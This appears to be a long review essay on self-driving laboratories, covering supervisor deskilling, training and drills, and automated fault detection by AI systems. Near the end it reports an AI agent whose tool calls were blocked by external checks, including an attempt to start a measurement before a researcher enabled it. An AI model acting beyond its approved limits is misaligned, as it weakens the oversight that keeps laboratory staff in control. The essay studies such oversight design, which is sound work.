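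Casner and colleagues also warn that their reassuring result about handling skills depends on pilots mastering those skills first. It might no longer hold if airlines gave new pilots less of that training.

Regulators already treat mental skills as more perishable than manual ones. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot may fly by sight without passengers after almost two years away from flying, but may fly on instruments after no more than six months away. A supervisor in the bottom row of the earlier table would wait more than six months, on average, for her next fault of any kind.

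### Endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors do without the software once they are used to it. When they searched the medical literature up to November 2024, they found several warnings that AI could erode doctors' colonoscopy skills but no original research on the subject.

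Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations without AI, 795 from roughly three months before the change and 648 from about three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

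Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

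Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not quite statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it. The study doesn't show that patients came to harm, but it was too small to rule that out.

It isn't clear that the doctors had lost any skill. They still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and it is hard to believe that people with decades of experience could forget how to find an adenoma in three months with that much practice. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they expected a marker on the screen. Budzyń and Romańczyk seem to think something similar, since they said in comments carried by The Hospitalist that the fall "points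 to a genuine change in behavior".

Workload is another possible explanation. The study includes 795 examinations from before the change and 1,382 from after it, including those with AI, although the second period was only about 12% longer. If the doctors were busier, they may have hurried. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, which would have helped to settle this.

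There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal. The Polish result warrants more research, but for now it is a weak basis for any general claim about experts who use AI.

Even if the whole effect is real, the clinics may have been right to use the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds 8.1 points when it is on, and exposure to it lowers detection by 6.0 points when it is off, a clinic finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. But in some trials the same doctors may have worked both with and without AI. If AI had already made them worse without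 it, the benefit measured in those trials would be too large. In the extreme case, AI adds only 2.1 points to the doctors' original rate, and the clinic has to use it in more than 74% of examinations to find more adenomas overall. These figures come from different patients, so they are only a rough guide to the trade-off, which Gan and Gan's simulated organisations also faced.

### What carries over to laboratories

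Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on how people interact with automation, to apply the findings to office work. They found the usual claim that people lose knowledge of a process when they stop taking part in it. But they note that this research typically studies physical tasks, often in emergencies, and they doubt that findings about plane crashes and nuclear accidents apply directly to an office. A laboratory is somewhere in between, with physical tasks but relatively few emergencies.

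The split between manual and mental skills probably carries over to SDLs, because it appeared both in pilots who had stopped flying and in pilots who were flying all the time. If so, a chemist who has supervised an SDL for two years could still pipette fairly neatly. She would be more likely to have trouble keeping a complicated procedure in her head or working out which of two instruments to trust. The 2026 opinion piece by da Silva and colleagues instead emphasizes hands-on expertise in its definition of deskilling. Some of what it describes, such as knowing when to question an automated result, is mental work, and the pilots' results suggest that this is the part to worry about.

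Laboratory supervisors could also fail to cross-check. A supervisor who sees an odd yield can often run the sample on a second instrument, just as the pilots could look at a second altimeter. She has more time than the pilots did, which should help, but it may not if it doesn't occur to her to check. Looking at another altimeter takes a second or two, so lack of time can't be the main reason about a third of the pilots didn't do it.

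The comparison with endoscopists is weaker. The doctors did the whole examination, and the AI only pointed things out. An SDL takes over both the physical work and the choice of experiments, so its supervisors lose far more practice. That could make the effect larger, but colonoscopy studies can't show by how much. Also, a doctor without AI has to do the same job straight away, whereas a laboratory can usually wait for a repair.

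Pilots and endoscopists work on tasks where somebody can establish the right answer, such as whether an aircraft was at its assigned altitude. Many laboratory skills are harder to test because the right answer in research is often unknown, so their loss would be easier to miss.

Both studies tested people who had learned the job before handing much of it to a machine, so the largest gap is the shortage of evidence about students who start with the machine. Simple physical skills are probably not the main concern, given how quickly novices learned to steer a robot arm. But nobody has shown that trainees can pick up chemical judgement in a similar way, and Casner's warning about initial mastery suggests that it would be wrong to infer this from studies of veterans.

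### Do supervisors gain more than they lose?

Scientists have always given up old skills for new ones. Few chemists today can blow their own glassware, and chemistry does not seem to have suffered. Supporters of SDLs can argue that bench work is another skill scientists can give up, and that people who stop doing it will have time for harder and more interesting science.

Ian Fairlamb, a chemistry professor at the University of York, co-directs ALBERT, a project that aims to build an SDL and trains doctoral students to work with such systems. In Scientific Computing World's *ALBERT paves the way for automation in chemistry*, he says that his research group is larger than it has ever been, because the new technology requires bigger teams. The group's science is more ambitious, and problems that might once have taken decades can now take a few years. He has seen no evidence that automation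 will reduce jobs. He expects synthetic chemists to do more desk work, which he wouldn't mind, having spent long hours as a student with hazardous and unpleasant materials. He thinks analysing and interpreting the results is what really matters.

Maqsood, Chen and Jacobsson (2024) make a similar case in *The Future of Material Scientists in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They expect closed-loop experiments to increase the intellectual load on researchers. A good idea used to keep a laboratory busy for months, but an SDL might give a preliminary answer within days or hours, so people will have to come up with ideas faster. They also expect programming, data analysis, planning and tinkering with robots to become more valuable.

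A student might even develop chemical judgement faster with an SDL than at the bench. A student who tries three recipes a week by hand will see about 600 results in four years. At the A-Lab's pace of 21 recipes a day, she could see that many in a month. If people develop judgement by predicting results and then checking them, she could get years of experience within her first term.

This is the best argument against the worry about trainees, and it may be correct. But it depends on the student making predictions, and the optimiser already makes them for her. It also depends on the results being right. If a worn pump delivers too little enzyme in every run, she will see hundreds of consistent results and confidently learn something false. She can learn which recipes work from a table of results, but learning how an experiment goes wrong is different, and people do that partly by making their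 own mistakes at the bench, such as spilling things.

Fairlamb's evidence about jobs doesn't settle the matter either. It comes from one group, and a group can grow because it has won funding. More importantly, a team can become larger and more skilled overall while fewer of its members can judge a doubtful sample. Fairlamb describes a senior research technician in his group who is as critical as the equipment and, like it, "a single point of failure". If that technician leaves, the group's new programming skills will not replace what he knows. Fairlamb also acknowledges a risk of losing some hands-on tinkering, but hopes deeper problem-solving will balance the loss.

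New skills also take time to learn. Fairlamb says that employers hiring people to make molecules increasingly expect programming, data science and the ability to evaluate machine-learning models. A student with four years who wants a job has good reason to spend them learning those skills instead of working at the bench, even if nobody tells her to.

Maqsood and colleagues expect SDLs to create some less skilled jobs, such as supplying clean vials, weighing dry chemicals and dealing with waste. If robots become cheap and as adaptable as people, they think the practical skills that now take up much of a doctoral student's day will disappear. They consider this a reasonable exchange, but for takeovers it is reasonable only if the robots can also deal with their own faults, because otherwise someone without practical skills will have to.

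A former bench chemist makes a related point in a Chemistry World article that recommends webinars from the statistical software company JMP. The chemist would gladly have handed over messy pigment preparation and tedious repeated sampling, but thinks it naïve to expect that scientists can automate only the work they dislike. The A-Lab, for example, also automated much of the interpretation that Fairlamb considers the important part.

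Some advocates of SDLs think users will need more bench experience. Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025) summarise a March 2025 workshop, supported by the US National Science Foundation, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*. They call for more investment in AI for science and include SDLs among the opportunities. But they write that a future with more SDLs demands hands-on laboratory experience "even more", because users need an intuition for how experiments work and go wrong.

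Ferguson and colleagues make this claim in one sentence of a long report and give no data for it. It deserves some weight because they are promoting the technology and have little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. It doesn't contradict Fairlamb, whose programme places its robotics students in working chemistry laboratories to help them understand day-to-day experiments. Those students get bench experience because the programme planned it, whereas students in a laboratory without an SDL get it because they have to run the experiments themselves.

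## Keeping supervisors able to intervene

Once a robot does the routine work, people no longer get practice from doing it, so someone has to plan that practice separately. Bainbridge suggested several ways to do this in process plants, as well as ways to make it less demanding for a person to take over. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these methods keeps SDL supervisors able to intervene, so the case for using them in laboratories relies on inference.

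### Working by hand

Her simplest suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they had to provide practice on a simulator instead.

A supervisor could make a few of the SDL's samples herself each month to maintain her handling skills, such as pipetting, and her sense of how a mixture should look. This would do less for her diagnostic skills, because most routine runs go well. In Casner's study of airline pilots, handling skills lasted better than mental ones, so repeating routine runs may protect the skills least at risk. She would gain more by also predicting each result, interpreting the measurement and deciding what to try next before looking at the optimiser's choice.

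The robot can keep running while people practice by hand, so the practice takes staff time but doesn't reduce throughput. A chemist who can make three recipes a week by hand would spend up to 8% of her working time making one a month. A student who has never done the work needs more practice at the start. Three months at the bench would take about 6% of a four-year doctorate.

Samples made by hand can also expose silent faults, such as the worn pump that delivers only 80% of the enzyme requested. If the robot repeats a mixture, the second has the same shortfall and the results agree. A supervisor who makes the mixture by hand adds the full amount, so her result differs. The best recipe is a poor choice for this check, because activity barely changes with concentration near an optimum. But where the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of enzyme, her mixture would react 25% faster than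 the robot's, which she would probably notice if measurements typically vary by about 5%.

### Simulators and planted faults

Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that a realistic one was needed only for training fast, accurate reactions. SDL supervisors usually have hours to respond, so a primitive one might be enough for them. She cited research in which simple pictures were enough to train people to detect some faults, if the faults showed up in steady readings. Learning to spot a gradual change, such as an optimiser requesting more and more enzyme, requires a simulator that shows the process over time.

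Developers are building simulators of SDLs, but mainly for other purposes. *MATTERIX* (2026) presents a framework for making digital twins, computer models of particular laboratories, so that researchers can design and test workflows before running them on real robots. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that stays linked to the physical laboratory and keeps a record of earlier runs. VERID is for AI agents, and its developers use cheap dyes instead of expensive biochemical reagents to work on the agents' laboratory skills. People could practise with dyes too, since a clogged needle delivers too little dye just as it delivers too little enzyme, but they wouldn't learn what an overheating reaction looks like.

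A trainer can also plant faults in real runs, for instance by loosening a fitting or swapping two reagents. The supervisor practises diagnosis and finds out afterwards whether she was right, which she often can't with a real fault. In the most reliable SDL in the earlier table, each of the four supervisors got a fault only every 200 days. Planting one fault a month for each of them would shorten the average gap to 26 days and use four of the month's 300 or so runs, or 1.3% of throughput.

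The drawback is that almost nine in ten of the faults the supervisor dealt with would then be drills. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A supervisor might also mistake a real alarm for another drill. Laboratories could avoid this by announcing drills that involve stopping faults, as many workplaces do with fire drills.

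Announcing a test of whether the supervisor notices silent faults would spoil it, but the test doesn't need the robot. A colleague could take a copy of last week's results, lower every yield that depended on one dispenser, and ask her to review it along with some unaltered copies. This would take perhaps an hour of her time and no runs, and the optimiser would never receive the false data.

Trainers can plant only the faults they have thought of. This may be why practising with puzzling instruments did not help Casner's pilots. A larger collection of faults would help, and *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for SDLs, recommends that laboratories record near misses and share anonymised data about them. A small group could then train on faults that had occurred only in other laboratories.

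### Strategies for unfamiliar faults

Written procedures can't cover every possibility, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought people could still practise solving problems with the information they had.

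One general strategy is to divide the system in half. Suppose that a workflow of 20 operations starts giving low yields. The supervisor can insert a sample of known composition halfway through. If the final reading is correct, the fault is probably in the first ten operations, and otherwise it is probably in the last ten. She then divides the faulty half again. This finds the faulty operation in at most

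$$\lceil \log_2 20 \rceil = 5$$

tests, whereas checking the operations one at a time could take 19. It works only if a single operation is at fault, the fault is present every time, and the laboratory has a suitable known sample for each stage. An intermittent leak could easily mislead her.

She can also ask what else a suspected fault would have affected, as with the wet vial that casts doubt on 14 others, or compare the suspect instrument with an independent one. These strategies take little effort to teach, and using them takes a few test runs when something goes wrong. The evidence for them is mostly indirect. Bainbridge cites research showing that learning to recognise faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones. This is a reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that general strategies work. Even experienced pilots often failed to cross-check, so supervisors would probably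 need to practise these strategies, not just hear about them.

### Alarms and obvious failures

Bainbridge wanted alarms wherever people have to notice a rare event quickly, and "if necessary even alarms on alarms". An SDL could have a second computer that messages the supervisor if the first one hasn't reported for an hour. Bainbridge also wanted the alarms to be analysed, because too many flashing lights confuse people. If a leaking dispenser affects 15 vials, one message that names the dispenser is more useful than 15 messages about the vials.

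A laboratory can also include a sample with a known result in every batch and raise an alarm if its reading is wrong. On a platform that prepares 16 mixtures at once, this reduces throughput by about 6%. Alarms compensate for the limits of human attention, but they don't preserve any skill, and they may leave supervisors with less practice at noticing problems themselves.

One very easy way for a laboratory to follow her advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously" is to record a failed experiment as missing instead of as zero. In the earlier example of two reaction conditions, recording a blank instead of the false 0% would have kept the better condition ahead, 80% to 65%.

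But the machine first has to detect that the transfer failed. *Safe-SDL* proposes that after each operation, an SDL should check that the laboratory is in the intended state, within set tolerances, and otherwise abort and log the failure. If each check took ten seconds, a run of 20 operations would take just over three minutes longer. The instruments must also be able to tell success from failure. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued and ended up with a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance. (The next generation of automatic fault detectors may do better.)

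### Decisions that people can follow

Bainbridge argued that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if others would be more efficient. This gives the supervisor a chance to exercise judgement. If operators can't follow the computer's reasoning, they can't trace a decision they disagree with back to the step they think is wrong.

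*Safe-SDL* describes a software framework called Osprey, in which a person has to approve each plan before any hardware moves. The plan shows how its steps depend on one another, what resources they need and how safe they are likely to be. But the paper warns that as laboratories become faster and more complex, human oversight could shrink to "a rubber-stamp function".

This could happen even in a laboratory that isn't very fast. At the Liverpool robot's pace of 86 experiments a day, a supervisor who spent half an hour each morning approving them would have 21 seconds for each. Approving a whole day's experiments in advance would also slow the laboratory's progress, because the optimiser couldn't use the morning's results to choose the afternoon's experiments.

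The supervisor might do better to pick five of the 86 experiments, write down what she expects from each and compare her predictions with the results. Bainbridge observed that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent". Making predictions would give the supervisor some practice. Predicting the result of every experiment would probably be a mistake. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the work.

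Clearer displays may also reduce how much supervisors learn about the process. *Safe-SDL* recommends that interfaces highlight anomalies and hide routine information, since too much data dulls people's vigilance. Bainbridge, drawing on memory research, wondered how much operators would learn about a process if the display was so good that they never had to think about it. If she was right to worry, a filtered display could help supervisors deal with an immediate fault but leave them knowing less about the process in the long term. Her point was speculative, and a laboratory could easily address it by giving trainees the unfiltered data.

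### Automating less

A laboratory can also keep supervisors in practice by leaving some of the work to them. In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, which drew on a workshop at North Carolina State University about the future of SDLs, Canty, Bennett and colleagues argue that including people in a complex workflow can be a lasting choice that makes the system more flexible and efficient, rather than a stage on the way to full automation.

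*Design of a Robot-Assisted Chemical Dialysis System* (Jung, Escobedo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built on roughly this principle. Dialysis purifies polymers and proteins. A chemist puts the product in a membrane and hangs it in a large volume of liquid, and small impurities pass out through the membrane. The process takes three to 21 days, and the chemist has to replace several litres of liquid every three to 24 hours.

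In the new system, a robot arm moves a holder carrying the membranes between up to six four-litre containers. The scientist prepares the membranes and fills the containers. She then shows the robot where each container is, by pushing the arm into position or steering it with a gamepad, and sets the transfer times. The arm makes the transfers on schedule and monitors the forces on it for safety, but it doesn't perceive its surroundings or change the plan. The system isn't an SDL, because no algorithm chooses experiments.

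Jung and colleagues deliberately chose a lower level of automation for dialysis, although commercial workstations can automate it by pumping in fresh liquid. They cite research linking high automation to complacency and to losses of situation awareness and skill. They expect less automation to keep scientists engaged with the procedure, help them correct errors more efficiently and let them keep developing hands-on skills. They also mention mentoring and enjoyment.

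The team tested prototypes with five research scientists in two rounds, using membranes filled with diluted tomato soup. In the first round, four participants wanted the robot to handle several people's dialyses at once. Two weren't sure whether the robot had saved a container's position, and two asked to see how the transfers were progressing. In the second round, all five found the gamepad easier than moving the arm by hand, but three still wanted more information about the transfers. The team added a countdown timer and a display of what the robot was doing.

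These requests suggest that people miss situation awareness when a machine doesn't support it, even in a simple task. But the study didn't measure situation awareness or skill, and nobody had to take over after a fault. Jung and colleagues plan to evaluate the system in real syntheses next.

The design may not have the effects Jung and colleagues hope for. It leaves the planning to people and gives the robot the physical transfers, but automating the actions is what hampered recovery in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. Moving a membrane probably takes so little skill that this hardly matters, but in that case the scientists also gain little by keeping in practice. Jung and colleagues also expect scientists to monitor the procedure continuously, which nobody can do for three days.

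The loss in throughput depends on the schedule. Six containers last six days if the membranes move once a day, but only 18 hours if they move every three hours. After that, somebody has to refill them, so a long procedure with frequent changes would still need a person at least once a day.

A laboratory can automate different tasks to different degrees. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a two-year plan for the field, recommends giving an AI agent only as much autonomy as the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions justify, and increasing it only as evidence of reliability grows. By this rule, an SDL could mix dyes unattended but would need a person's approval to heat a large flask.

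*Safe-SDL* proposes a similar scheme in which a system typically moves up a level after hundreds of operations without an incident and automatically moves down after an incident. This is fairly weak evidence for moving up, since 300 operations without an incident show with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about 1%. Moving down also returns work to people who may not have done it for months, so a laboratory that adopts this scheme would need to keep them in practice while the system operates at the higher level.

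### What training exists

Much of what SDL builders have written about training supervisors consists of proposals. *Safe-SDL* calls for training and certification so that operators understand what a system can do, recognise when to step in and "maintain skills for manual operation when autonomous systems fail". This is close to what Bainbridge wanted, but the proposal is one short paragraph in a list of topics for future research and includes no syllabus or test.

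Canty and colleagues divide the people who work with SDLs into developers, technicians and users. Developers need to know their science and robotics, and can practise on low-cost systems. Technicians monitor, repair and restock the machines, and could get short certificates for particular instruments from a university or manufacturer. Users choose hypotheses and oversee the learning process, possibly from another institution, and "will have to practice overseeing the SDL". Canty and colleagues say users need tools for this practice, as well as teaching materials that describe the situations they may face and how to resolve them.

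This division of labour is sensible, but it could make some takeovers harder. The technician who finds a wet vial may not know how a leak would affect the reaction. The user may know the chemistry but be hundreds of miles away, and Canty and colleagues allow that a user's expertise could be purely computational. Technicians and users would therefore need to practise diagnosing faults together, since separate certificates wouldn't show that they could do so as a team.

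Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that over-reliance on automation could produce scientists who can't critically evaluate its results. They recommend virtual laboratories for people without access to a real one, and tests of whether people trust an AI system's decisions the right amount. In July 2026 they still listed a national education consortium as open, along with their milestone for virtual laboratories and assessment.

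Existing courses mostly teach people to build and program SDLs. NIST's *A Low-Cost Robot Science Kit for Education* describes LEGOLAS, a $300 kit that the University of Maryland has used in hands-on courses for four years. Acceleration Consortium's *Autonomous Systems for Discovery* lists five short courses. In the first, students build a colour-matching SDL from LEDs and a light sensor. For the final project, students design and build an SDL in person with equipment such as liquid handlers and mobile robotic arms, according to Acceleration Consortium's *Course Content*. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Building an Affordable Self-Driving Lab*, present a low-cost system for teaching physics students about machine learning.

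Building an SDL probably teaches people a good deal about how one breaks. A student who has wired up a light sensor will have some idea why it might give a false reading. She learns much less about how to judge whether a yield is plausible, especially if her experiments use coloured lights instead of chemicals.

The published evidence on these courses is thin. *A Low-Cost Robot Science Kit for Education with Symbolic Regression* (2022) reports that the kit worked well in two Maryland courses and that its developers adjusted the lectures and equipment after seeing what students found difficult. Some final-year students said they had received job offers because of the course. This suggests employers value the training, but it doesn't show whether students could rescue a failing run. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how trained and untrained people handle SDL faults, and the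 closest study is the Livermore one on steering a robot arm, in which demonstrated paths may have helped people.

### Paying for practice

Institutions buy SDLs to run more experiments, so managers may see little reason to pay for a chemist to repeat a robot's work or for a robot to run drills. Canty and colleagues give some grounds for this worry, although they discuss validation rather than practice. They report that research funding goes mostly to scientific results instead of infrastructure, and that only a fraction of SDLs repeat experiments to guard against systematic errors. Many SDLs are too tied to their funders' goals to have time to repeat other groups' studies. Laboratories that don't find time to check the data they publish seem unlikely to find time for drills.

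Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators turned off the automatic control at night and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. She thought the operators valued their skill, in a job that was otherwise "very boring but very responsible". The story suggests that managers may resist letting staff practice manual control even when the staff want to.

Practice can produce something the laboratory needs anyway. A sample made by hand checks the robot's accuracy, so a manager could reasonably count the work as quality control. Canty and colleagues argue that this kind of validation would help convince industry to invest in self-driving laboratories. Some practice also takes no robot time, such as reviewing altered data or running drills while the machine waits for a delivery.

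Where practice uses robot time, it may still save more than it uses. Monthly planted faults for four supervisors would use 1.3% of an SDL's capacity, or about five days a year. If the SDL loses ten days a year because people miss faults or handle them badly, the drills would have to prevent half of that loss to make up for the robot time they use, without counting staff time. A single worn pump could spoil a week of runs, so ten days doesn't seem far-fetched. But nobody seems to have published how much time SDLs lose in this way or how much of it practice would prevent, so the saving is unproven and both are worth measuring.

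The objection is strongest for laboratories with cheap samples and safe processes. Those that can detect silent faults, stop the machine and wait a week for an expert may be right to spend little on practice. The objection is much weaker for laboratories that handle dangerous reactions or whose results affect a drug programme, because a mistake there could do far more harm than a few days' delay. Some of that harm would fall on people outside the laboratory, so its manager has too little incentive to prevent it.

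Aviation regulators address part of this problem by requiring pilots to have flown recently. Certification of SDL operators could do something similar if funders or insurers required it. The certificates would need to expire, because a lifetime certificate would show only that the operator once had the skill.

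## Machines that detect and repair their own faults

Drills, hand-made samples and certificates are meant to keep supervisors able to step in. A laboratory could instead try to reduce its need for supervisors by building an SDL that finds and fixes its own faults. Most existing machines are far from this. Wu and colleagues write that current designs often assume near-perfect automation, with robot arms programmed to reach for fixed positions, so every object has to be exactly in place.

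### How a fault detector works

A fault detector compares what should have happened with what did happen. Suppose that a robot has to fit a disposable tip onto a pipette before it draws up a reagent. The process could go like this:

1. The software looks up the intended state. There should now be a tip on the pipette and one fewer in the rack.
2. A camera or another sensor records the actual state.
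3. The software compares the two and reports a fault if they differ by more than a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms.
4. It classifies the fault. The rack may be empty, for example, or the arm may be misaligned.
5. It chooses a response, such as trying again, making a repair (perhaps by taking a tip from another rack) or calling a person.
6. It checks the result, because a repair can fail too.

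*BioMARS* (2025) describes a robotic system for biology experiments that checks camera frames in two stages. An image-recognition model first compares the frames with a library of 23 visually distinctive actions, which takes less than a second. If a frame looks abnormal, a vision-language model (an AI model that handles both images and text) compares it with an ideal picture of the step, using a prompt such as "attach pipette tip".

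The right response depends on what each option costs. Let $s$ be the chance that a retry works, $r$ the cost of the retry, $h$ the cost of calling a person, and $d$ the extra damage if the retry fails. If the software calls someone after a failed retry, trying again is cheaper on average when

$$s > \frac{r + d}{h + d}$$

Suppose a retry takes one minute and calling a person takes 30. If a failed retry does no damage, the software should try again even if the chance of success is only 4%. If a failed retry would ruin a sample that took four hours to make, the software should retry only if the chance of success is at least about 90%. It can estimate that chance only if it has classified the fault correctly, so a classification error can easily lead to the wrong response.

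### What current detectors can do

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, tested failure detection and classification on simulated chemistry robots. They generated more than 20,000 recordings of robots doing over 70 tasks. To produce failures, they added errors to the robot's movements, changed physical properties such as friction, or put steps in the wrong order. They then trained a vision-language model to judge whether a failure had occurred, when it happened, how serious it was, what type it was and how to correct it.

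| Test environment | Correct on whether a failure occurred | Correct on how serious it was | Correct on the type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 83.2% | 73.2% |
| New objects | 79.2% | 53.1% | 59.9% |
| New scenes | 85.6% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| New objects and new scenes | 71.0% | 46.0% | 48.7% |

General-purpose AI models scored between 47% and 60% on detecting whether a failure had occurred, even in the familiar environments, so the special training clearly helped. But the bottom row is important because research laboratories often change their glassware and rearrange their benches. In that row, the specially trained model was wrong about the seriousness and the type of failure more than half the time, so software that relied on it would often choose a poor response. A laboratory could reduce the problem by retraining the model on its own equipment.

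The 90.8% is the share of all recordings, successes and failures alike, that the model judged correctly. The data contained plenty of both, but failures are much rarer in a working laboratory. Suppose that an SDL does 200 operations a day, that 99% of them succeed, and that the detector is wrong 9% of the time about both successes and failures. It would usually find the day's two faults, but it would also raise about 18 false alarms. If 99.9% of operations succeeded, there would be about 100 false alarms for each fault it found. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more faults. If the software responds to a false alarm by repeating a step that had worked, it may add the same reagent twice.

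Wang, Sun and colleagues also used their model as a live supervisor for two robot-control programs. They tried eight combinations of program and task, with 25 attempts each. The success rate rose in all eight, by 4 to 16 percentage points (one to four extra successes), so the improvement probably isn't luck. But recovering from a failure is much harder than noticing one. The average success rate only rose from 41% to 50%, which means the supervisor eliminated about 15% of the failures.

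The software could turn the model's advice only into a fixed set of movements, which limits what it can repair. Training on simulated images also leaves a gap between the model and real laboratories. Wang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The live trials also appear to have been simulated. The control programs they tested fail much more often than a typical SDL, which repeats programmed movements, so the improvement in a typical SDL may be larger or smaller.

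*Labference* (2026) reports a similar gap between choosing a correction and carrying it out. In its weighing task, a robot adds standard weights to reach a target, so the right weight to add depends on the current reading. If a weight misses the pan, the reading stays the same and the robot has to try again. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the correct weight in all ten trials but completed the task in only eight. It sometimes dropped weights, and its long deliberation times would limit its practical use.

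*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile robot with a camera system, LIRA, that inspects the robot's work. LIRA completed 13 inspection and reasoning tasks in existing laboratory workflows, and in one workflow the arm spent 34% less time moving than in an earlier version. This is encouraging, but a system that failed an average of one task in ten would still complete 13 in a row about a quarter of the time. The tasks also did not include repairs, and Zhou and colleagues say that their example was not a fully autonomous closed loop.

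A model's accuracy on one kind of inspection does not reliably predict its accuracy on others. *Chemist Eye* (2025) describes a safety monitor for SDLs whose best model was 97.5% accurate at judging whether workers were wearing lab coats. On another set of queries, the same model's accuracy ranged from 50% to 97%.

Cameras can catch some faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. In one LabRobFail failure, a glass rod enters a beaker at the wrong angle, so the robot doesn't stir the contents enough. The run continues, but the error is visible. A camera is unlikely to help with the worn pump that delivers 80% of the enzyme requested, because the wells look much the same. To detect that fault, the laboratory needs a balance, a flow sensor or a sample with a known result.

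### Deciding when to call a person

La Agente Óptima, an AI system that sets up and supervises optimisation campaigns, can retry a run that fails before analysis or pause the campaign so that it can resume later. Retrying suits temporary faults, and pausing leaves time to call a person. Neither helps if the software treats a fault as an ordinary result, as happened in one of the system's trials.

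*La Agente Óptima* reports that trial in detail. The AI system was looking for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent that would give a contact angle (the angle at which the edge of a droplet meets a surface) of 65°. Its program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, so the optimiser treated the mixture as extremely bad. The first failure was a mixture with more ethanol than the platform could prepare. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Two later failures involved mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to those that had given the best results so far, and the false values steered the optimiser away from this promising region.

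The experimentalist traced the measurement errors to a backlight that had shifted slightly, which kept the image software from finding the droplet's outline. Nobody told the AI system about the backlight, but it worked out from the results that the program should have treated failed measurements as missing data. It proposed a new campaign that kept the 18 valid results, retried a failed mixture up to twice, and left the result blank if it still failed. The next five experiments all worked. The AI system repaired the record, which many people would have found tedious, but a person had to find the physical cause.

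The AI system did better in a second trial, on a platform that runs reactions in flowing liquid. The first experiment gave a yield of exactly zero, and the platform marked the analysis as valid. When the operator asked the AI system to investigate, it retrieved the raw spectrum and found a strong signal elsewhere but no real peak where the product should have appeared. This supported the zero yield. The system supplied much of the chemical judgement that a supervisor needs when a yield looks suspicious, but only after the operator had become suspicious of the result.

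For the rest of that campaign, the AI system was set to halt after five results in a row with no yield or no peak. How well such a rule works depends on how often recipes really fail, so someone who knows the chemistry has to set the threshold. In this campaign, only two of 23 experiments yielded nothing, so five in a row would be strong evidence of a broken instrument. In an earlier human-directed campaign on the same reaction, 27 of 50 experiments yielded nothing. If zeros occurred at random at that rate, a campaign of that length would have about a 68% chance of five in a row even with no fault.

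In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe a different rule, which they tested in Toronto. A person approves a set of limits once, including the measurement method, the number of measurements and the samples the AI agent may use. The agent then acts without asking, as long as it stays within them. Separate software checks each request before it reaches the instrument, so enforcing the limits doesn't depend on the agent recognising its own mistakes.

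In the test, the agent analysed 28 reactions that people had prepared. The checks refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls. In one case the agent had tried to start a measurement before the researcher enabled it, and in others it had resubmitted the same sample. In its longest period without a message from a researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It flagged two samples that had probably not transferred properly, and chemists agreed. Detecting the faults did not lead to a recovery, and neither sample had yielded usable data by the end of the test.

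The limits control what the agent may do, but an unwise measurement within them would pass every check. The checks also don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop or a trigger that would pause the campaign for human review. When the researcher wanted more measurements partway through, the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the record without passing through the approval step.

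Liu and colleagues write that their design shifts human intervention to "exceptional decisions requiring expert judgment". They present this as an advantage, and it does save people a lot of routine work, but it also closely resembles Bainbridge's description of what automation leaves to the operator.

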